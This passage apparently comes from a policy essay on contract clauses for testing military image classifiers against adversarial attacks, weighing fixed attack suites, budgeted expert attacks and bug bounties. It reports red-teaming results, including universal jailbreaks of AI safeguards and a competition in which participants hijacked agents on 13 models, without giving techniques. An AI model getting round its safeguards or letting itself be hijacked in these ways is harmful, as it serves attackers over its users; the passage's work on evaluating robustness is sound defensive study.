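5. **Review.** If the model fails, the government shall give the contractor the successful images and the means to reproduce them under agreed security controls. The contractor has ten working days to show that an attack exceeded the limits or that a label was wrong.
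6. **Changes.** The contractor shall report every change to the weights, code, thresholds or compression. The government may repeat the test on the changed version before accepting it.
7. **Later discoveries.** If, within 24 months after acceptance, an attack within the limits in clause 1 reduces accuracy on the same images below 60 percent, the contractor shall correct the defended model at its own expense, regardless of acceptance.

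Clause 7 matters because acceptance is normally conclusive. A vendor would probably charge more for taking on this risk. The remaining steps, such as the log of hypotheses and the second team's reporting line, belong in the government's test plan.

### Objections

The budget and the single extension limit the search for attacks, which vendors may object has no natural end. The result therefore shows only that the model withstood that much effort.

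The objection that adaptive tests aren't repeatable is stronger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that research has questioned whether red-teaming gives reproducible results, and that the team's makeup, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can change them. This casts more doubt on passes than on failures. The vendor can easily repeat a successful attack by running the same software and checking the same images, but when a team finds no attack, another team might have found one. Comparing the two teams' scores gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on the people. Scores of 66 and 65 percent would be more reassuring than 66 and 40.

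A vendor might also call the test unfair because its competitor faced different attacks. The army can answer by giving testers the same budget and access for each product, since a vendor that withheld its code would otherwise get an easier test. Some unfairness remains if the testers know one type of defense better than another. They can reduce it by trying any attack method that works on one product on all the others.

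If a person-week costs $6,000 and an hour on a graphics processor costs $3, the effort in clause 4 comes to $102,000. That is about 1 percent of the price of a $10 million classifier, but about half the price of a $200,000 one. The buyer of the $200,000 classifier could share the test with other buyers of the same product, or run only the fixed attacks and accept that they support a much weaker claim.

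The last objection is that the results could help an enemy. Any weakness the test finds would exist even if nobody on the army's side had looked for it. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their attacks would be more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would go on using defenses that only appear robust. Tramèr and colleagues told the designers of the thirteen defenses about their attacks before publishing, and didn't believe that any deployed system relied on those defenses. Neither argument justifies publishing a working attack on a drone that an army already uses. The army should classify the attack and share it only with people who need it to repair the model.

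### Attack suite, expert attack or bounty?

A contract could require a model to withstand a named suite of attacks, an expert attack with a fixed budget, or an open bounty that pays anyone who breaks the model.

| Requirement | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Named attack suite | The model withstands these attacks at these settings | Whether an attack designed for the defense would work |
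| Budgeted expert attack | A team with known skills, access and resources failed to disprove the claim | Whether a better team or more time would succeed |
| Open bounty | Few or no participants found a valid attack during a given period | Whether any skilled attackers tried |

A named attack suite takes little effort to run and is repeatable, and a vendor can run it before delivery. The contract should specify the software library and version, since Cinà and colleagues found large differences between versions of the same attack. But even a good suite can miss weaknesses. AutoAttack's creators had tested it on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke. On two of those four, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely.

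An expert attack gives the strongest evidence for an acceptance decision, because the army knows who tried, what they tried and how long it took. Even when every product fails, the time can show an improvement that a simple pass or fail would hide. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But finding a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's safety rules in general, once took its testers only minutes and later took longer.

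A bounty can attract far more people. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model, so a rule that allowed no successes would have rejected all 13, even though some were much harder to attack than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. Testers who compare several language models could therefore save time by developing attacks on the most robust one first.

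The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI think bounties could help keep safeguards effective after release, much as vulnerability reports do for ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. An army couldn't give the public a classifier trained on secret images, but it could offer the bounty to people with clearances or use an unclassified copy. A bounty suits the period after acceptance better than the acceptance test, because the army can't control when skilled people will try. Under clause 7, a valid attack on the delivered model would require the vendor to repair it.
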